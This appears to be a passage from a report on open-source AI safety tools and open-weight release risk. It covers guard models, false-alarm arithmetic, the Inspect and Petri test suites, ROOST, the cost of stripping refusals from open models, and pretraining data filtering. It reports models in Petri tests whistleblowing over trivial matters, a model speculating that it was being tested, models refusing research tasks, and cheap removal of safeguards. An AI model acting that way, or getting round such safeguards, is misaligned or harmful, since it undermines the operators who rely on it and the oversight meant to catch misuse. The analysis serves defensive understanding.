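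*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), an outside test, found a sharper weakness. It paired each of 1,000 conversations, written with the help of language models, with three policies of rising difficulty. The easiest had about 16 separate rules. The next added exceptions and conditions, such as a rule that applies only if the user mentions location data. The hardest used the same kind of structure but with invented concepts, so that a model couldn't rely on what it already knew about safety rules. The guard had to name exactly the rules the conversation broke, usually five to seven.

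| | Separate rules | With exceptions and conditions | With invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |

Most developers don't need a model to name every broken rule, since correctly identifying one is enough to block a message. But when the larger gpt-oss-safeguard was given a whole policy with exceptions, it was wrong about more than half of the rules that it or the answer key listed as broken. Checking one rule at a time greatly improved accuracy, partly because the researchers had already gathered the relevant exceptions for each rule. It also required about 29 checks per conversation instead of one.

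These policies were longer than OpenAI advises. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written with ROOST, a nonprofit that maintains open safety tools, suggests 400 to 600 tokens (words or pieces of words). In *SafePyramid*, the exceptions and conditions alone added about 1,200 tokens. The result is therefore a reason not to give the model a company's full rulebook, but it is weaker evidence about how the model handles short policies.

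Guards that accept a user's policy have since become common, and Ponak writes in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community* that most of the open safety models released in 2026 work this way. Mistral's Shieldstral takes a yes-or-no question, such as whether an image promotes violence, and returns the probability of "yes". It is small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. Ponak points out that a guard can score well in testing because its built-in judgement happens to match the tester's rules, and then fail on a different policy. Ponak also found that Shieldstral does better with detailed policies than with terse ones. A policy that works well on one guard may therefore need rewriting for another, which limits how far developers can share policies along with models.

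### Rare harms and false alarms

A guard model that does well in tests can still produce mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. If 100 of a service's 1,000,000 requests are harmful, a guard that catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 90 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
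| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flags are correct, or about one in 112. At two minutes per flag, a person would need 336 hours to check them all. If the service blocked every flagged request automatically, it would refuse 9,999 harmless requests and still let ten harmful ones through.

Test sets hide this problem because they contain a much higher proportion of harmful text than ordinary traffic does. About two-fifths of the examples in Google's test set for ShieldGemma were harmful. On a set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, the guard in the example would catch 90 of the harmful ones and wrongly flag one harmless one. Its F1 score would be 0.94, compared with 0.02 on the million requests.

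The share of a guard's flags that are correct depends on how common harmful requests are, as well as on how good the guard is. If 10,000 of the million requests were harmful, the guard would catch 9,000 of them and raise 9,900 false alarms, so nearly half of its flags would be correct. That is acceptable for a forum with a lot of spam. Requests for help with biological weapons are much rarer, so a service that looks for them needs either a far lower false-alarm rate or a second check.

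Suppose a slower, more careful guard rechecks the 10,089 flagged requests and confirms 90% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones. That leaves 81 catches and about 500 false alarms, so review now takes about 19 hours. The slower guard processes only 1% of the traffic, but 19 harmful requests get through instead of ten. The calculation assumes that the second guard's mistakes are unrelated to the first's, which is optimistic if both come from the same base model.

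OpenAI uses this arrangement for biology and self-harm. Small, fast classifiers flag anything that might be relevant, and Safety Reasoner examines what they flag. The developer can tune the first stage to miss very little, because the second will remove many of its false alarms. Even so, safety reasoning took as much as 16% of all computing power in some of OpenAI's launches, which may be too expensive for a small company.

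### Shared test suites

Developers can use a test suite, which doesn't block anything by itself, to check whether a model or a safeguard works. Outsiders can use it to check the developers' claims. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published its testing software, Inspect, in May 2024.

The AI Security Institute's *Inspect* describes the three parts of an Inspect test. A dataset holds the questions and the expected answers or marking instructions. A "solver" puts each question to the model, either directly or through several steps in which the model can use tools or criticise its first attempt. A "scorer" marks the result by comparing text or by asking another model to judge it. Inspect also logs the test.

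In one sample question, Hannah and Noah are on a patio with a sweater in a bucket. Noah leaves, and Hannah later moves the sweater to the pantry. The model has to work out where Hannah will look for it. The tester can put the same question to a model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Mistral by changing only the model's name in the command.

Inspect standardises the testing procedure. Two laboratories that each report a refusal rate may have used different questions, allowed different numbers of attempts or counted partial answers differently. Running the same Inspect test with the same settings removes those differences. Inspect doesn't determine which tests a laboratory should run or what score is good enough for release, and a laboratory can still publish only its best results.

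There is good evidence that organisations use Inspect. According to the AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, Inspect has more than 240 contributors, and a companion collection, Inspect Evals, has more than 200 ready-made tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, retired its own software after trying Inspect for three months. METR, which measures how well models carry out long tasks, built its testing platform on Inspect. Other governments also use Inspect.

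Apollo Research argues in *Apollo is adopting Inspect* that a common framework becomes more valuable as more developers join, because they can exchange tests without rewriting them. They would also share any bug in Inspect's scoring code. According to Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0*, Inspect Evals now accepts code changes only from contributors its maintainers have approved in advance, although anyone can report a fault or list their own tests.

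Inspect suits questions that a tester can write beforehand. Anthropic's Petri, released in October 2025, tests for behaviour that may appear only in a long exchange. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language, for example an AI agent that finds evidence of fraud in its employer's files. A model called the auditor then plays the other characters, invents the files and tools, and talks to the model under test. The auditor can go back and try a different approach if the first one fails. A third model, the judge, scores the transcript for traits such as deception or flattery, and the researcher reads the worst transcripts.

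Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 models with 111 such descriptions. Some models tried to report their employer to outsiders for wrongdoing, even when the employer was only putting sugar in sweets. Anthropic suggests that they were following familiar story patterns more than trying to reduce harm. A fixed list of questions might easily have missed this behaviour.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's own model, had the best overall score, slightly ahead of GPT-5. Anthropic called the comparison provisional. The 111 situations could not cover many unusual cases, and Sonnet 4.5 tended to speculate about whether it was in a test, which makes its good behaviour harder to interpret. Anthropic also had an obvious conflict of interest in designing a test that compared its own model with competitors' models.

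In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit (Mitchell, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, 2026), so that other developers would regard the results as neutral. Petri's third version has an add-on that makes tests more realistic by running the model inside real coding software, such as Claude Code or Codex, with the instructions and tools it would have in ordinary use (Meridian Labs, *Petri Dish*).

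Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic also reports that the UK institute made Petri a major part of its tests for whether models sabotage AI research. The institute's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) cites Petri and found that Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5 often refused the research tasks. Inspect has been used more widely, since several organisations that didn't build it now depend on it.

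### Tools for agents

Agents need further protection because they act as well as write. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, which announces a group of companies that share security tools, lists several open projects for protecting agents, each addressing a different weakness.

SPIFFE is a standard for giving programs an identity, and SPIRE is software that implements it. SPIRE checks where and how a program is running and then issues it a short-lived cryptographic credential. Suppose a company's payment system accepts instructions from one approved agent. An impostor on the same network could claim to be that agent, but the payment system would refuse it because it lacks the credential. The check doesn't help if the real agent follows a malicious instruction in an email, because its credential is still valid.

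Safetensors is a file format for model weights. An older format common among Python programmers can carry instructions that run when the file is opened, so opening a model from a stranger could infect the user's computer. A Safetensors file holds only the numbers and a description of how to arrange them. The format protects the user's computer, but it doesn't show whether the model has learned harmful behaviour.

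Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails is a toolkit for placing checks around a model. A developer can add rules for the user's message, the documents the application retrieves, the tools the model tries to use, and the final answer. One rule might call a guard model such as Llama Guard, and another might keep a bank's chatbot from discussing medical treatment. These rules help prevent conversations and actions the developer has thought to forbid.

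Nvidia's NOOA prevents harm less directly, by making agents easier to test and trace. After an agent deletes the wrong files, a developer who reads a good record of what it did can find the step that went wrong and add a check there.

Writing the rules into an agent's instructions and relying on it to obey is easier than any of this, but it works less well. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared that method with a separate guard that examines each action. In every violation they tested, the agent used a tool it was allowed to use, so the guard had to check the details of the action. A payment tool might be permitted, but not for that amount or recipient. The best setup with a guard cut the success rate of attacks by 40% to 44% and also blocked fewer legitimate actions. If 20 attacks in 100 had succeeded before, 11 or 12 would still succeed, so the guard alone is not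 enough to protect a bank account.

### ROOST and evidence of use

ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), founded by Google, OpenAI, Roblox and Discord, began in February 2025 with $28 million in initial funding. Its president is Camille François, whose report on the San Francisco meeting called for safety tools that are easier to install, so ROOST is partly an attempt to carry out that report's programme. Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer* reported at the launch that ROOST's partners had agreed to use the tools and contribute code, which is one way to address free riding.

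ROOST maintains two main programs, both for platforms where people post or chat. Osprey applies rules to events such as new accounts and posts. One rule at the social network Bluesky, about 20 lines long, targets T-shirt spam by labeling an account as a spammer if it is new, comes from a country on a high-risk list and links to a known spam site. Coop sends flagged items that need human review to a moderator, along with the background needed to judge them. It also records the decision and can report child sexual abuse material to the American clearing house for such reports. ROOST also runs a community for open guard models, including gpt-oss-safeguard and Shieldstral.

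Bluesky is the best-documented user of Osprey. In July 2025, Columbia's Institute of Global Politics reported only that Bluesky planned to adopt it. Chang later reported in *How Bluesky Transformed their Safety Operations with Osprey* that Osprey was processing more than 45 million events and taking over 100,000 enforcement actions a day. Safety staff could write rules without waiting for an engineer, and they went from adding 13 new rules a month to 22. Chang also estimates that Bluesky saves about $70,000 a year on data storage.

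Chang writes for ROOST, so the case study is partly promotion. But Off Protocol's *Episode 9*, a podcast from Bluesky's side, confirms that Bluesky uses ROOST's tools heavily. ROOST's *Osprey* also lists Discord and Matrix as users. Coop has a shorter record, and ROOST lists three organisations that use it, including the messaging platform Kyodo and the software company Notion. ROOST's *Coop 1.0* reports that one unnamed user expects to cut its annual spending on safety tools by about 95%.

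These figures show that companies run the software and save money, but not how many of the 100,000 daily actions were correct or how much abuse the rules missed. In November 2026, ROOST announced research into the accuracy of tools that detect child sexual abuse material, which should help fill part of that gap. The figures also mostly concern spam and abuse on social platforms, so they are weak evidence about stopping people from misusing a frontier model.

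There is less evidence that developers use open guard models. In late August 2026, Hugging Face listed 5,595 downloads of OpenAI's larger gpt-oss-safeguard model in the previous month. OpenAI's general-purpose model of the same size, gpt-oss-120b, had more than three million a month in an earlier count. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since a company can download a guard once and check millions of messages with it. The safeguard figure also excludes the smaller version, which costs less to run. Still, the gap is so wide that most people who download the general model probably don't add this guard.

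Like OpenSSL before Heartbleed, ROOST could end up with many users and too little money. According to its roadmap, some advanced features depend on continued funding and a larger team.

### What is left for a small developer

Small developers get a lot from these tools. The weights of gpt-oss-safeguard are free, the licence allows commercial use, and developers can run the model without sending users' messages to another company. A start-up that wants to block scams can begin without collecting thousands of examples, and it keeps the model even if OpenAI loses interest. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* welcomes the fact that nobody can withdraw the model. Critics worry about the same permanence when a company publishes the weights of a highly capable model.

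Running the larger version takes one H100, an expensive data-centre chip. The developer then has to write the policy. The user guide recommends four parts: instructions, definitions, what does and doesn't break the rules, and borderline examples. It advises against words like "usually" and recommends stating which rule takes precedence when two conflict. Adding more policies to the same request slightly lowers accuracy, so a developer concerned about several harms has to either accept more mistakes or use more computing power.

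In March 2026, OpenAI published ready-made teen safety policies on topics including dangerous challenges and harmful body ideals. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) says that even experienced teams struggle to turn a general aim into precise rules. It calls the policies a starting point and says they don't include all of OpenAI's internal rules and safeguards. A developer in another country would have to translate them and check them against local law and slang.

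The developer also has to test the guard on its own traffic, decide how many false alarms its users will tolerate, and find people to review doubtful cases and hear complaints. It has to repeat this work whenever the product changes or users find a new way to cause trouble. In the earlier example of ten developers sharing a filter, whether sharing saved any money depended on the cost of adapting it. These tools make adaptation cheaper by replacing retraining with editing, but much of the remaining cost is staff time, which a free download doesn't reduce.

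These safeguards work only if the operator wants to use them. A guard model returns a label, and the operator decides whether to act on it. Petri can reveal that a model deceives people, but the developer can release the model anyway. An honest operator may loosen a filter because customers complain about false alarms. Better tools can help with that problem, but not with an operator who means harm.

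## What a determined bad actor can do with an open system

Critics of open release build their case around the operator who means harm, and the case needs four premises:

1. Whoever runs a model decides whether external safeguards run with it.
2. Anyone who has the weights can train away the built-in safeguards at low cost.
3. One altered copy can serve many people.
4. Nobody can undo a release.

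Tse and colleagues accept all four premises, although Z.AI, which helped write their framework, publishes some of the most capable open-weight models. If the premises hold, an open model is only as safe as the least protected copy that a misuser can find and run. Whether publishing the model does more harm than good also depends on what defenders gain and on what misusers could do without it.

The premise about external safeguards is hard to dispute, and it applies to watermarks as well as filters. A hosted service can put a hidden mark in the text or images it produces so that other people can recognise them as AI-made. Someone who runs a downloaded copy can leave the mark out, which makes fake images and mass-produced propaganda harder to spot.

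The dispute over built-in safeguards is mostly about how much work it takes to remove them. According to Casper and colleagues, enough further training on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make removal laborious.

### Who counts as determined

A determined bad actor is someone who intends harm and will spend time, money or skill to get past safeguards. François and colleagues left such people largely out of scope when they made the case for shared safety tools. These actors' means vary enormously, and Tse and colleagues distinguish four levels.

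| Level | What people at this level have |
|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Ready-made software and published tricks; they don't change the weights themselves |
| Skilled developers | A single server and publicly available tools for altering models |
| Professional teams | Enough engineers to retrain a whole model and build agents around it |
| Well-resourced actors | Expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to the original developer's |

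The levels measure ability, not determination. A skilled developer may alter models for fun and have no wish to hurt anyone, while a would-be poisoner may be an ordinary user with a lot of patience. A company that hosts a model can try to exclude some of these people, but a developer who publishes the weights makes them available to people at all four levels.

Ordinary users can also benefit from work done at the levels above. If a professional team strips a model's safeguards and publishes the result, an ordinary user only has to download it. The effort needed to remove a safeguard therefore indicates how many people could be the first to remove it, which may be far fewer than the number who end up with an unprotected model.

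### The cost of removing a refusal

In May 2026 the Financial Times and the safety group Alice tested how easily people could remove refusals from well-known open models. The newspaper's account, carried in the Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, describes how its reporters stripped the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions that the original had refused, including one about the lethal dose of a poison. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about spreading toxic gas through a crowded indoor space and wrote code to steal credit card details.

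Journalists removed safeguards in minutes, a task Tse and colleagues assign to skilled developers, so the two lowest levels are no longer clearly distinct. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the newspaper that removal used to take a more informed and persistent person but was now much easier for an average one. Google called it "a known technical challenge facing all open models".

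The newspaper showed that the models no longer refused, but did not show that they gave useful help. It reported neither the number of questions nor any expert judgement of the answers, and the lethal dose of a poison is the sort of fact found in reference books. Llama 3.3, released in 2024, was also well behind the frontier by the time of the test.

Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3, a much more capable model from Z.AI, fills part of that gap. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. According to ITmedia's Japanese article *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*, the lowest figure came from deceptive wording alone and the highest from an altered copy of the model.

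Making that copy took about 2,200 hours of chip time and cost about $4,400. On 64 chips, the job would take about a day and a half. The altered model refused about 3%, 2% and 12% of the time on three standard tests of harmful requests. The released version had refused about as often as Anthropic's own models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. The alteration did little damage to the model's abilities. The altered model performed equally well on science and lost only a few per cent on some measures of cyber skill.

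The $4,400 covers only computing, and Anthropic's researchers have expertise that most criminals lack. Still, that is tiny compared with the cost of developing a leading model, and a small criminal group could afford it. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it had reasons to publicise a rival's weakness. But anyone with the weights and the computing power can check the result.

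Fasano and colleagues add that the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. That comparison is fair for attacks that use deceptive wording, but it means less for the altered copy, because outsiders can't alter Claude's weights. The gap therefore reflects both how well each company built its safeguards and who holds the weights.

Removing refusals matters more as models improve, because a weak model contains little dangerous knowledge. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap in dangerous ability between models with and without safeguards widens as models get larger.

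### Altered copies in circulation

The maker of one program that removes safeguards told the Financial Times that people had used it to create more than 3,500 altered models since its release the year before, and that others had downloaded those models 13 million times. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its publication.

The source of these figures may want them to look large. They average about 3,700 downloads per model, and one person or automated system can account for many of those. They also don't show why people wanted the models. Tom's Hardware notes that developers make such versions mainly for simulated attacks, in which security staff test their own defences. The figures are good evidence that altered copies are plentiful, but they don't reliably indicate how many people use them to do harm.

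The evidence of actual harm is stronger for image models. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. People have altered these models, shared them and used them for a serious crime, so the removal of safeguards is not only a laboratory concern. This doesn't show how often the same will happen with weapons or cyberattacks, where a misuser needs much more than the model's output.

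### Models that don't refuse to begin with

Sometimes there is little to remove. In August 2026 the nonprofit SaferAI reported on GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the model was only a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks, and it refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI set. (Dual-use work has both harmless and harmful applications.)

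*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives a more mixed picture. CAISI downloaded the model's weights, ran them on its own servers, and gave the model 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them. It also resisted the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks fairly well, and that jailbreak often made its answers less detailed.

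CAISI then gave it ten longer tasks in which an agent had to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The tasks contained no explicit sign of a malicious purpose, and the model never refused. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models in the test, but less often than other Chinese ones.

The two sets of results probably differ because the testers framed their tasks differently. GLM-5.2 seems to refuse when a request sounds criminal and to help when the same kind of work sounds professional. A bad actor who leaves out the motive may therefore not need to alter the model. Closed models can have this weakness too, since defenders and attackers ask for much of the same work, but a company hosting a closed model can also look at the account and its earlier requests.

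Both tests used the model as published, so they measure what Z.AI built but not how well it would survive tampering. For that reason, CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on misuse. Z.AI seems to have added more safeguards to the next version, GLM-5.3. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that the company trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Of these safeguards, only the training is part of the weights.

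### One altered copy and a thousand misusers

Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse an open-weight model and only ten of them can remove its built-in safeguard. At first the safeguard stops the other 990, which looks like a success rate of 99%.

Then one of the ten publishes an altered copy. After that, the safeguard stops only people who don't find the copy or can't run it.

| Share of the 990 who find and can run the copy | People the safeguard stops | People who get through |
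|---|---|---|
| None | 990 | 10 |
| 10% | 891 | 109 |
| 50% | 495 | 505 |
| 90% | 99 | 901 |

The outcome depends much more on how the copy spreads than on how many people could have made it. If a hosting site took the copy down and the share of people who found it fell from 50% to 10%, the takedown would stop 396 more people. Most of them would be less determined, because a determined person keeps searching.

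If ten actors can remove a model's safeguards, and each independently has a 5% chance of publishing the modified copy, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%. A tougher safeguard that only two of them could remove would cut that chance to 1 − 0.95<sup>2</sup>, or about 10%. Safeguards designed to resist removal can therefore be useful even if they don't stop everyone.

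But the people who publish altered models needn't be among the 1,000. Many are hobbyists or security testers who don't plan to hurt anyone. If 200 such people could remove the safeguard, and each had the same 5% chance of publishing the result, a public copy would be almost certain. The thousands of altered models already public suggest that this usually happens with popular models of modest size. Gemma 4's safeguards may have held back unskilled people for only an hour and a half.

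### Breaches of closed models

Closed models fail too, as defenders of open release point out. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria use AI, most of it closed, to plan attacks. The Irish Times notes that technically skilled groups have got past the safeguards of the most advanced closed models. Tse and colleagues point out that customers who fine-tune a closed model through its API can override its safeguards without holding the weights.

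A published trick for getting past a hosted model's safeguards is much like an altered copy of an open model, because many people can use what one clever person worked out. But the company hosting the model can block the trick for every customer. Anthropic, for example, invites security researchers to submit possible ways around Fable 5's cyber safeguards for review.

Suppose that 495 people learn a trick for bypassing a hosted model's safeguards, and the company fixes the problem after two weeks. That allows 990 person-weeks of misuse. If the same people have an altered copy of an open model for a year, they have 25,740 person-weeks, or 26 times as many. This calculation overstates the hosted model's advantage because it assumes that the company hears about the trick and that the fix works. Someone who keeps a trick private may be able to use it for much longer, and new tricks will replace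 old ones. Even so, being able to fix a model reduces the damage from each failure.

Theft is a more serious challenge to closed laboratories. A thief with a closed model's weights can do whatever a downloader of an open model can. If the thief publishes the weights, the result is an unplanned open release. A laboratory that relied entirely on filters and account checks would then have almost no safeguards left.

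Publishing a model's weights gives any bad actor access to them, and keeping them closed makes that less likely. If a laboratory faced a 5% chance each year that someone would steal and publish its weights, the chance over three years would be 1 − 0.95<sup>3</sup>, or about 14%. A state that stole a model might also prefer to keep it secret, which would leave other bad actors without access. Delay has some value too, and Semafor reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found the best open models to be four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability.

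So the reply succeeds against anyone who assumes that closed models are safe. It doesn't weaken any of the four premises about open models, because the vulnerability of closed models is no reason to leave open ones unprotected. But it does mean that closed laboratories should also build safeguards into their models' weights, in case they ever lose control of those weights.

### People who want the safeguard to work

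Most people never try to remove a safeguard. A shop that uses an open model on its help page wants it to refuse abusive requests, and a person who asks for dangerous advice on impulse may give up at the first refusal.

Built-in safeguards also protect users from other people. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 worked as an agent with access to made-up emails, calendar entries and documents, some of which contained planted instructions. None of the 31 publicly known attacks hijacked it. When CAISI developed attacks specifically against it, the model withstood more attempts than other open-weight models did, but fewer than closed American ones. The person running the model is the potential victim of these attacks and has no reason to remove the safeguards, so making the weights open does little to weaken them.

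Tse and colleagues warn that even fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can erode a model's safety training. A hospital that trained a model on its own records might weaken the model's refusals without noticing. The hospital would need to retest the safeguards afterwards, and a shared test suite would make that much easier.

### The hardware barrier

The remaining reply is that the biggest open models are too expensive for most misusers. Tom's Hardware makes this point about GLM-5.3, which still needs enormous computing power to run at a workable level after someone has removed its refusals. Tse and colleagues likewise think that, for the largest models, the risk comes mainly from well-resourced actors. In the example of 1,000 misusers, costly hardware would limit the share who could use the altered copy.

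This is a real obstacle today, but a bad actor can often get round it by using a smaller version that the developer published alongside the large model. The smaller version of GLM-5.3, called Flash, refused only 14% of harmful requests after Anthropic altered it. In another test, reported by ITmedia, Flash combined known flaws into a chain of attacks on Google's Chrome browser. This took 20 minutes of human work and eight hours of model time, and cost $20.40. Updated browsers should resist flaws that their makers have already fixed, so the result is most worrying for people who are slow to install updates.

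A group with enough money could also run a large altered model and sell access to it, so its customers wouldn't need the hardware to run it themselves. Unlike a downloaded copy, this service would have a central operator that the police or a cloud company could shut down. But the group could start again elsewhere with the same weights, perhaps in a country where nobody would interfere.

The hardware needed to run an open frontier model is a more reliable barrier to misuse than the model's refusals, but it is temporary and developers don't control it. As chips improve and small models catch up with older large ones, more people can run models with the same abilities.

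### Which premises apply to tools, and which to weights

The four premises have very different consequences for a company that shares a safety tool and one that shares a capable model.

| Premise | Shared safety tool | Shared weights of a capable model |
|---|---|---|
| The operator decides whether external safeguards run | True; a malicious operator leaves the tool out | True; everyone who downloads the model can become its operator |
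| People can train away built-in safeguards | True of a guard model, but altering one copy leaves other copies intact | True, and cheap for the models tested so far |
| One altered copy can serve many people | An altered filter gives a misuser little, though a way past the original can spread | True, as far as people can find and run the copy |
| Nobody can undo a release | True, but operators who want protection can install a newer version | True, and misusers can keep the old version |

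Anyone who runs an open model or an open filter can alter their copy, but publishing a filter doesn't give a misuser a capable model. If a bank and a scammer download the same guard model and the scammer ruins his copy, the bank's still works. A guard model's weights can be as easy to alter as any other model's, but the bank only has to make sure it downloads the genuine version.

The ease of removing safeguards from a capable open-weight model matters more because people can share altered copies and the developer cannot withdraw them. Once anyone, at any skill level, removes the safeguards, the altered model can remain available indefinitely to people who could never have removed them themselves. The main uncertainties are how much effort removal will take on the next generation of models and how many misusers can afford to run them.

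Some shared software helps both legitimate users and criminals. A company can use an open agent harness to record and restrict what its agents do, but a criminal can delete the restrictions from the same harness and connect it to an altered model. A developer therefore can't assume that a release is harmless merely because it contains no model weights.

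## Safeguards built to survive changes to the model

Developers who publish weights can't stop people from altering them, but they can try to make the safeguards hard to remove. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, call a safeguard durable if it makes removal by changing the weights impossible or significantly harder. They compare this with the ratings given to safes. A TL-15 safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but the rating doesn't cover better tools or more time.

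### Durability as a cost

The durability of a safeguard is the cost of undoing it, including computing, skilled work, time and suitable training data. A misuser can compare that with the cost of getting the same help elsewhere, perhaps from another model or a hired expert. The following ratio is only an illustration, not an established measure:

durability ratio = cost of undoing the safeguard / cost of getting the same capability elsewhere

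Removing the safeguard is the cheaper route only when the ratio is below 1. Anthropic's researchers spent the $4,400 shown in the table on computing to strip the refusals from GLM-5.3. The other costs in the table are invented.

| Situation | Undoing the safeguard | Cheapest alternative | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model has only ordinary refusal training | $4,400 | $50,000 | 0.09 |
| Its developer adds a more durable safeguard | $60,000 | $50,000 | 1.2 |
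| A rival then publishes an equally capable model with only refusal training | $60,000 | $4,400 | 13.6 |

The durable safeguard raises the price of the capability from $4,400 to $50,000. The rival's release brings it back to $4,400, although the first model's ratio is now higher than ever. So a high ratio shows that a particular model isn't the easiest route to a capability, but not that the capability is hard to get.

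The ratio also applies only to the first person who removes the safeguard, because others can use the altered copy if that person publishes it.

### Filtering the training data

Refusal training teaches a model not to share dangerous knowledge but leaves that knowledge in the weights. Developers can instead remove dangerous text before training, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough public test of this idea. The researchers, from the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, tested it on biology that could be relevant to weapons.

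Their filter had two stages. A language model compiled a list of suspicious terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 scientific documents, and a program searched the training data for them. About 92% of documents passed this search and needed no further review. A small classifier then checked the documents that contained two or more of the terms and removed those it classified as dangerous. Because the quick search came first, the classifier needed only about 0.83% as much computing as training the model did.

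The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded everything the word search had flagged, including a lot of harmless text. This removed about 8% of documents in the main phase of training. A milder version used the classifier in a shorter final phase and discarded about 5% of that phase's documents instead of 9%.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text. Each had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens. They tested the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46% on this test, while random guessing would score 25%, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone. They also made a version in which the model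 never saw the options side by side.

On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a trained model's internal processing of a dangerous subject. The researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology.

Filtering had a much clearer advantage when the researchers tried to put the knowledge back by training the models further on text about the missing subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 updates to their weights and about 300 million tokens of this text, more than ten times as much as models protected by methods applied after training. Further training on unrelated text quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on filtering. A hospital that adapted a filtered model to its own records would therefore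 be unlikely to restore the dangerous knowledge by accident.

Running 10,000 steps costs very little. The attempts took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, which comes to about $68 at $2 per chip-hour, the rate implied by Anthropic's figures for GLM-5.3. Success would have cost more, but O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more for little extra money.

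They expect suitable training data to be the main expense of undoing a filter. The WMDP tests and their accompanying documents, which cover fairly harmless material, cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous data might require rarer expertise. But researchers don't yet know how good the data would have to be, so the cost is very uncertain. If poor data were enough, it might be hundreds of dollars.

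### Where filtering has worked less well

Anthropic published its own study the same month, August 2025. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to score every training document for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They removed documents above a chosen score and trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered.

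Filtering lowered accuracy on questions about harmful subjects from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so accuracy above chance fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8, and most of the measured knowledge remained. The researchers found no significant loss on tests of general knowledge, science, code or prose. They didn't test whether further training would restore the knowledge that was removed.

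They also found that a filter can do well in testing but badly in use. In tests on artificial documents, the best classifier, a large Claude model with written instructions, scored an F1 of 0.96. A much smaller classifier scored 0.94 and needed little enough compute to run on all the training data. When the large model rechecked what the small one had flagged, the filtering no longer reduced harmful knowledge. They suspect that real training documents differed too much from the artificial ones.

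OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss is a more worrying case. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it filtered the model's training data, especially for hazardous biosecurity knowledge. But Casper and colleagues cite a later study that found the filtering ineffective. They suggest that success may depend on the details of the filter, and note that developers often don't disclose how much data they removed or how much computing power they used for filtering, so outsiders can't easily tell why one filter worked and another didn't.

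According to Casper and colleagues, filtering seems to produce durable safeguards when developers remove a whole field of science or engineering, but not when they target a niche topic or a general tendency such as toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues' explanation is that technical facts are precise and come from a small share of documents, so a model that hasn't been trained on them can't easily infer them. But a model needs no special knowledge to produce rude text or to try to help with a crime.

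O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about dangerous biology to the training data, hoping this would make models even safer than filtering alone. It didn't work, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because they made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### Training a model to resist tampering

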